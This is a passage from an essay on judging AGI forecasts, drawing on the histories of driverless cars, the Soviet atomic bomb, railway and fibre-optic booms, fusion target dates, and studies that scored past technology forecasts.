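The studies are more useful for judging how an individual lab is doing. Agrawal and colleagues' strategy earned about 1.1% a month among companies that had listed on the stock market within the past three years, much more than among established ones. If that pattern still holds, the movements of Anthropic's engineers should be a better guide to its share price than staff movements at most large companies are to theirs. Its filings may also help. *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover* (Dey, Haslag and colleagues, 2025) compared 8.6 million career histories with companies' filings and found that what companies wrote about turnover changed with their actual staff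 flows, especially where most of the staff were highly skilled.

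## Did the same signals foretell success or failure in earlier technologies?

Driverless cars, atomic bombs, railways and fibre-optic networks have all arrived, so we can compare the early signs with what happened. These cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they show that a sign can correctly indicate whether a technology will work and still mislead people about when it will be ready or who will make money from it.

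### Driverless cars

In the 2010s, companies set dates for driverless cars and missed many of them. In early 2017 Tesla aimed to introduce full autonomy that year, according to Inverse (2017). In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. The first robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

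Google's date is harder to judge. Fortune (2016) reported that the company intended to have the technology for a marketable self-driving car ready by 2020. In October 2020 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Google met its target if it meant a working service in one place, but anyone who expected driverless cars in most big cities by then was wrong by years.

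Hiring was a poor guide to what Google would build. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, fits its system to other companies' vehicles. Yet Fortune found more than 40 people on the Google team with experience in the car industry, including in exterior design and manufacturing, which could have suggested that Google was going to make cars. Fortune, however, thought Google was more likely to use an outside manufacturer or license the technology.

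Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Google's self-driving car project, left in August 2016. IndustryWeek's *Google Self-Driving Car Research Head Chris Urmson Leaves* (2016) links his departure to the project's move from research into products. SiliconANGLE's *Tech lead, two others leave Google’s self-driving car unit* (2016) cites a New York Times report that he had argued with Larry Page, the chief executive of Google's parent company, about changes in direction.

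Other early members of the team had become rich. According to a Bloomberg story carried by The Independent, from 2010 Google gave some staff bonuses and equity in the project. After several years it multiplied these awards by a factor based on the project's estimated value, and paid out some or all of the money. Dice's *Google Shows You Can Pay Tech Pros Too Much* (2017) recounts that by late 2015 the sums were so large that several veterans no longer needed a job. The payments reportedly did not depend on selling a driverless car.

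These exits were mainly evidence about Google's management and its pay scheme, though an outsider in 2016 could have taken them as a sign that the technology had stalled. Some of the people who left kept working on it. Urmson co-founded Aurora, whose driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, and his colleague Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI. Like Google's pay scheme, Anthropic's flotation has made many employees rich, so a run of exits there in 2027 would be unsurprising whatever its researchers had discovered.

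Waymo lost another group of leaders between December 2020 and May 2021. CFO Dive lists its chief executive, John Krafcik, its finance and safety chiefs, its treasurer, and its head of manufacturing and supply. In FreightWaves' *Krafcik steps down as CEO of autonomous driving leader Waymo*, an analyst said the company was "not all the way there yet" and its business strategy was "a bit murky". That was a fair description of Waymo in 2021 but a poor guide to its future. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

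Knowing who stayed was at least as informative as knowing who left. Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on the project since 2009 and led its technology, became one of Krafcik's two successors. News stories that listed the departing executives could easily make it seem that the company had lost more of its leadership than it had.

Spending didn't show which company would succeed either. Ford and Volkswagen committed about $3.6 billion to Argo AI, which closed in October 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Someone who took this spending as a sign that driverless taxis were coming would have been right, but might have expected them from the wrong company.

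### Why a silence was informative

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

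Flyorov was right about the bomb project, though his letter may not have made much difference. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. According to Scientific Russia, Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work by the time the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943.

The silence about nuclear fission was strong evidence because it was so unusual. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission within a year of its discovery, and they would not normally stop, because they build their reputations by publishing first. The missing papers would also have come from many separate laboratories, so one group's lack of results could not explain the gap. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how one group of physicists tried in spring 1939 to restrict what others could learn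 about chain reactions. American journals began holding back papers on the subject in 1940.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if there was a secret bomb project and a 5% chance if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 18, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 67%. But the war had also drawn many physicists into work on radar. If that made the silence 30% likely without a bomb project, the ratio would be 3, and the suspicion would rise only to 25%. Flyorov could improve on the second estimate by checking whether physicists were still publishing on other subjects.

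A missing reply to a single paper is weaker evidence. In 1940, Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to their paper helped to convince the Soviets that the United States was building a bomb. The bookseller points out that the Americans might instead have stayed silent because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany.

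Flyorov's evidence also gave almost no indication of when a bomb would be ready. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, but the journals would have published just as little fission research in 1942 if the work had needed another ten years.

AI labs already keep many of their methods secret from competitors, so one more unpublished method is very weak evidence. Sudden silence from a lab would be stronger evidence if the lab had been publishing regularly. Forecasters should take notice if several labs had been reporting how much of their research AI performed and all stopped reporting it within a few weeks. They would still have to consider ordinary explanations, such as a new law or a government request.

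### The Soviet bomb arrived four years early

American intelligence had much more than journals to work with but made a worse forecast. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the CIA office responsible for the estimates expected the Soviet Union to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the office called mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. It circulated the same dates again on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

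The office seems to have been slow to learn of its mistake. According to the National Security Archive, its analysts repeated the mid-1953 date about three weeks after the Soviet test, and three days before President Truman announced it.

The analysts relied heavily on estimates of how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had. They also used the American project as a guide to how long each stage should take. Steury points out that this made no allowance for Soviet spying, for the help of German scientists or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

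Better evidence had come from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 a source reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Chemists could use calcium this pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and such a large amount had no other use. Shipping documents later showed three railway wagons of it going to a Soviet uranium plant.

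The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a June 1947 report, CIA analysts acknowledged that this seemed to point to two large reactors, but they discounted it because they estimated that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for a project of that size. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the CIA didn't know about.

A report of worry among Soviet leaders was also misleading. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, says that slow progress seriously worried the very top of the Soviet leadership in mid-1947. Even if that was true, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only two years later. Leaders can be unhappy with a project because it is failing or because they set an impossible deadline.

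The calcium was a resource commitment that deserved a large likelihood ratio because, unlike a data centre, it had only one plausible purpose.

### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Investment booms have been a better sign that a technology matters than of when it will become profitable. In 1846 the British Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of new railway, more than twice the length of the network in 1843. Spending on railway building peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income, a larger share than AI investment takes in the United States today.

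Investors in the 1840s were right that railways would transform Britain. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. But builders never laid about a third of the authorised track, and railway shares lost around two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The share prices of 1845 were a poor forecast of profits.

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable, partly because many people believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, promoted this figure, and a US government report repeated it in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. It was actually doubling about once a year, which is about eightfold growth over the same period.

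Only a few percent of the new American fibre was carrying traffic in 2002, the year WorldCom went bankrupt. Online video later created much of the demand the builders had hoped for, but by then many of the original investors had lost their money. The builders' spending had looked like independent confirmation of fast growth, but many of them relied on the same wrong growth estimate.

Investors in the railway and fibre booms were betting on how much people would use technologies that already worked. Trains had been carrying paying passengers between Liverpool and Manchester since 1830, and fibre-optic cables were carrying calls long before 1996. Investors in AI can make the same kind of bet on today's models, but AGI doesn't exist yet. The earlier booms are therefore more useful for judging whether data centres will make money than for judging when AGI will arrive.

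### Fusion's target dates

Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, does not yet work commercially, so it is a useful check on statements about technologies at that stage. These are some of the best-known fusion targets.

| Project | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, an international reactor in France | In 2006: first operation in 2016 | In 2024 the project set a new date of 2034 for starting research |
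| National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory | More fusion energy than laser energy by 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |
| Lockheed Martin | In 2014: a prototype in five years | No prototype by 2019 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | In 2018: net energy by 2025 | By 2025 it was aiming for 2027 |
| Helion | In 2021: net electricity in 2024 | Not achieved in 2024 |

In both 2006 and 2024, the planned start of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, was ten years away. A forecaster who tracked only the stated dates over those 18 years would have learned nothing except that the project's schedules were unreliable.

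The list consists of famous targets, and missed targets tend to become famous, so it exaggerates how often fusion projects are late. It also mixes very different milestones. The National Ignition Facility's result in 2022 was a scientific success, but the lasers drew far more electricity than the reaction released as heat. A headline could fairly report that fusion had produced more energy than it used, even though there was still no commercial product for a power company to buy.

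Helion also agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and its chief executive said the contract included financial penalties if it failed to deliver. That makes the date somewhat more credible than one in a press release. But a start-up with little revenue may have more to gain from a famous customer than it could lose in penalties, and it could go bankrupt before paying them.

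AI companies find out sooner than fusion companies whether they are wrong. A fusion company may spend five years building a machine before it can test its main claim, whereas AI labs release new models every few months. Outsiders can therefore correct an overoptimistic AI lab's forecasts sooner, at least when the lab names milestones short of AGI.

### How often technology forecasts come true

Individual cases are easy to choose to suit an argument, so several researchers have scored large collections of old forecasts.

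The best-known collection of past technology forecasts is a 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 innovations they expected by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized" (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses would use computers widely, but wrong that people would hibernate for months and use nuclear explosives for mining.

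Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they most likely meant that that many would come true, which would make them extremely overconfident.

| Forecasts | Scored by | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions made from 1890 to 1940 | Wise | Less than half |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Albright | About 45% |
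| Those about computers and communication | Albright | About 80% |
| Technology forecasts looking at least ten years ahead | Mullins | 37% |
| Military technology forecasts | Kott and Perconti | At least 76% |

The first row comes from *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976). Wise also found that technical expertise helped little, if at all, and that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Forecasts of what AGI will do to jobs may likewise be less accurate than forecasts of AGI itself.

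Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would be successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins estimated that random guessing would have succeeded 21% of the time.

The military figure looks far better. It comes from *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), which says that the exact rate depends on how one defines an accurate forecast. An earlier study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), also called the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 "respectably high". But the forecasters in the table answered different questions, and some questions are much easier than others. In *How Feasible Is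 Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) complains that old collections of forecasts rarely include a simple alternative forecast for comparison, and he finds Mullins's model of random guessing unconvincing. So nobody can say whether the military forecasters were more skilled or had easier questions.

Forecasts about computing seem to have been unusually accurate. Albright attributes this to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data. This is some reason to give trends in AI performance more weight than trends in most technologies, as long as the AI trend measures what is being forecast.

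Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. That would suggest trusting insiders more about whether AGI is possible than about when it will arrive. However, Mullins's later study doesn't support the finding about experts. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts it analysed ever came true, compared with 52 of the 78 based on quantitative trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so neither result is a firm guide to experts in general.

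### Are forecasts usually too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues found that predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early, and so did Mullins. This result seems to contradict the common view that technologists are always too optimistic, but it depends on which forecasts the researchers could count.

A forecast's error can be measured in years only if the event eventually happens. Mullins had event dates for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. Any technology among the other 187 that still hasn't appeared after its deadline was forecast too early, and leaving out such cases makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were. But not all of the 187 should be counted as too early, because many concerned populations or economies rather than inventions.

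A smaller distortion works in the other direction. The 1964 RAND report predicted some things that already seemed to exist. For example, it forecast a light rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, but the bazooka dated from 1942. Mullins suspected that the researchers were misreading these forecasts. Counting the older inventions as fulfilling them would make the forecasts look many years too late, which may help explain why expert forecasts that came true did so about six years early on average.

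*Futurism's Track Record* draws on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions. It reports that educated opinion in any period usually underestimated what would become possible, while futurists judged this better but often expected it too soon. The description of futurists doesn't fit Kahn and Wiener especially well, since many of their failed predictions still haven't come true. The overall pattern does fit driverless cars, which sceptics wrongly dismissed and most companies promised too early.

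### Choosing a comparison class

A forecaster has to decide which past technologies resemble AGI before using any of these records. This choice determines the base rate, and it can affect the forecast more than all the news about departures and hiring.

Suppose a lab says it will build AGI within three years. One forecaster compares this with the five fusion targets above, all of which failed. To avoid concluding that success is impossible, the forecaster uses a common method and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 7, or 14%. Another forecaster uses Albright's 80% for computers and communication. The first forecaster's odds are 0.17 and the second's are 4, which is 24 times as high. The first forecaster would need to see about 17 independent departures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, to reach the second's odds.

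Neither class is a good match. The fusion targets are a handful of well-known failures, and Albright's figure is for innovations that had 33 years to appear. A better class would contain forecasts about three years ahead by companies already selling a weaker version of the product. Google's self-driving car project in 2016 would be closer, although it had only test vehicles.

The forecaster should also choose the class using only what people knew at the time. Somebody could have listed the "technologies whose performance had doubled every year for five years" before seeing how each one turned out, but not the "technologies that improved exponentially until they transformed the economy."

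Survivorship bias, the tendency to remember the cases that lasted and forget the rest, is hard to avoid. Suppose 100 companies try to build a new technology and 20 succeed. Prominent founders leave 12 of the 20 successful companies along the way, and 48 of the 80 that fail. Someone who studies only the successes will notice that most of them lost a founder, and may conclude that such exits are a good sign. But 60% of both groups lost one, so the likelihood ratio is 1, which means the exits are not evidence of either success or failure.

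Comparisons with railways and the internet have the same weakness, because those booms left something useful behind. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. It attracted worldwide attention but ended without achieving its main aims. A forecaster who includes the railways because of their heavy investment should also include projects like this one, though they are much less famous.

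Using several reference classes is usually safer than searching for the perfect one. AI resembles computing in the 1960s because its costs and capabilities follow measurable trends. It may also resemble fusion if AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made. A forecaster who thinks both comparisons are reasonable can make a forecast from each and average the two, giving more weight to the closer match.

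### Why a fixed discount for hype doesn't work

The cases here show that a fixed rule for correcting forecasts can do very badly, even one that driverless cars and fusion seem to support, such as doubling every waiting time.

| Forecast | Original date | Date after doubling the wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's self-driving technology, forecast in 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | Public service in one area in 2020, half a million weekly rides by 2026 |
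| Soviet atomic bomb, forecast in July 1948 | mid-1953 | mid-1958 | August 1949 |
| ITER's first operation, forecast in 2006 | 2016 | 2026 | 2034 at the earliest |

Doubling the predicted time makes the forecast for driverless cars more accurate if the event is widespread use, but less accurate if it is the first public service. For ITER, even the doubled time is far too short. For the Soviet bomb, doubling increases the error from four years to nine.

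The forecasts erred in different directions partly because the forecasters had different incentives. Google and the fusion companies were forecasting their own success. The CIA was forecasting a rival's, and its analysts found it hard to believe that a country with poor ore could keep up with the United States. It could therefore be a mistake to discount an outside expert's forecast in the same way as one from a chief executive who is raising money.

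Recent AI forecasts also give reason not to double everyone's waiting times. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly, so doubling would have improved some of their forecasts and made most others worse.
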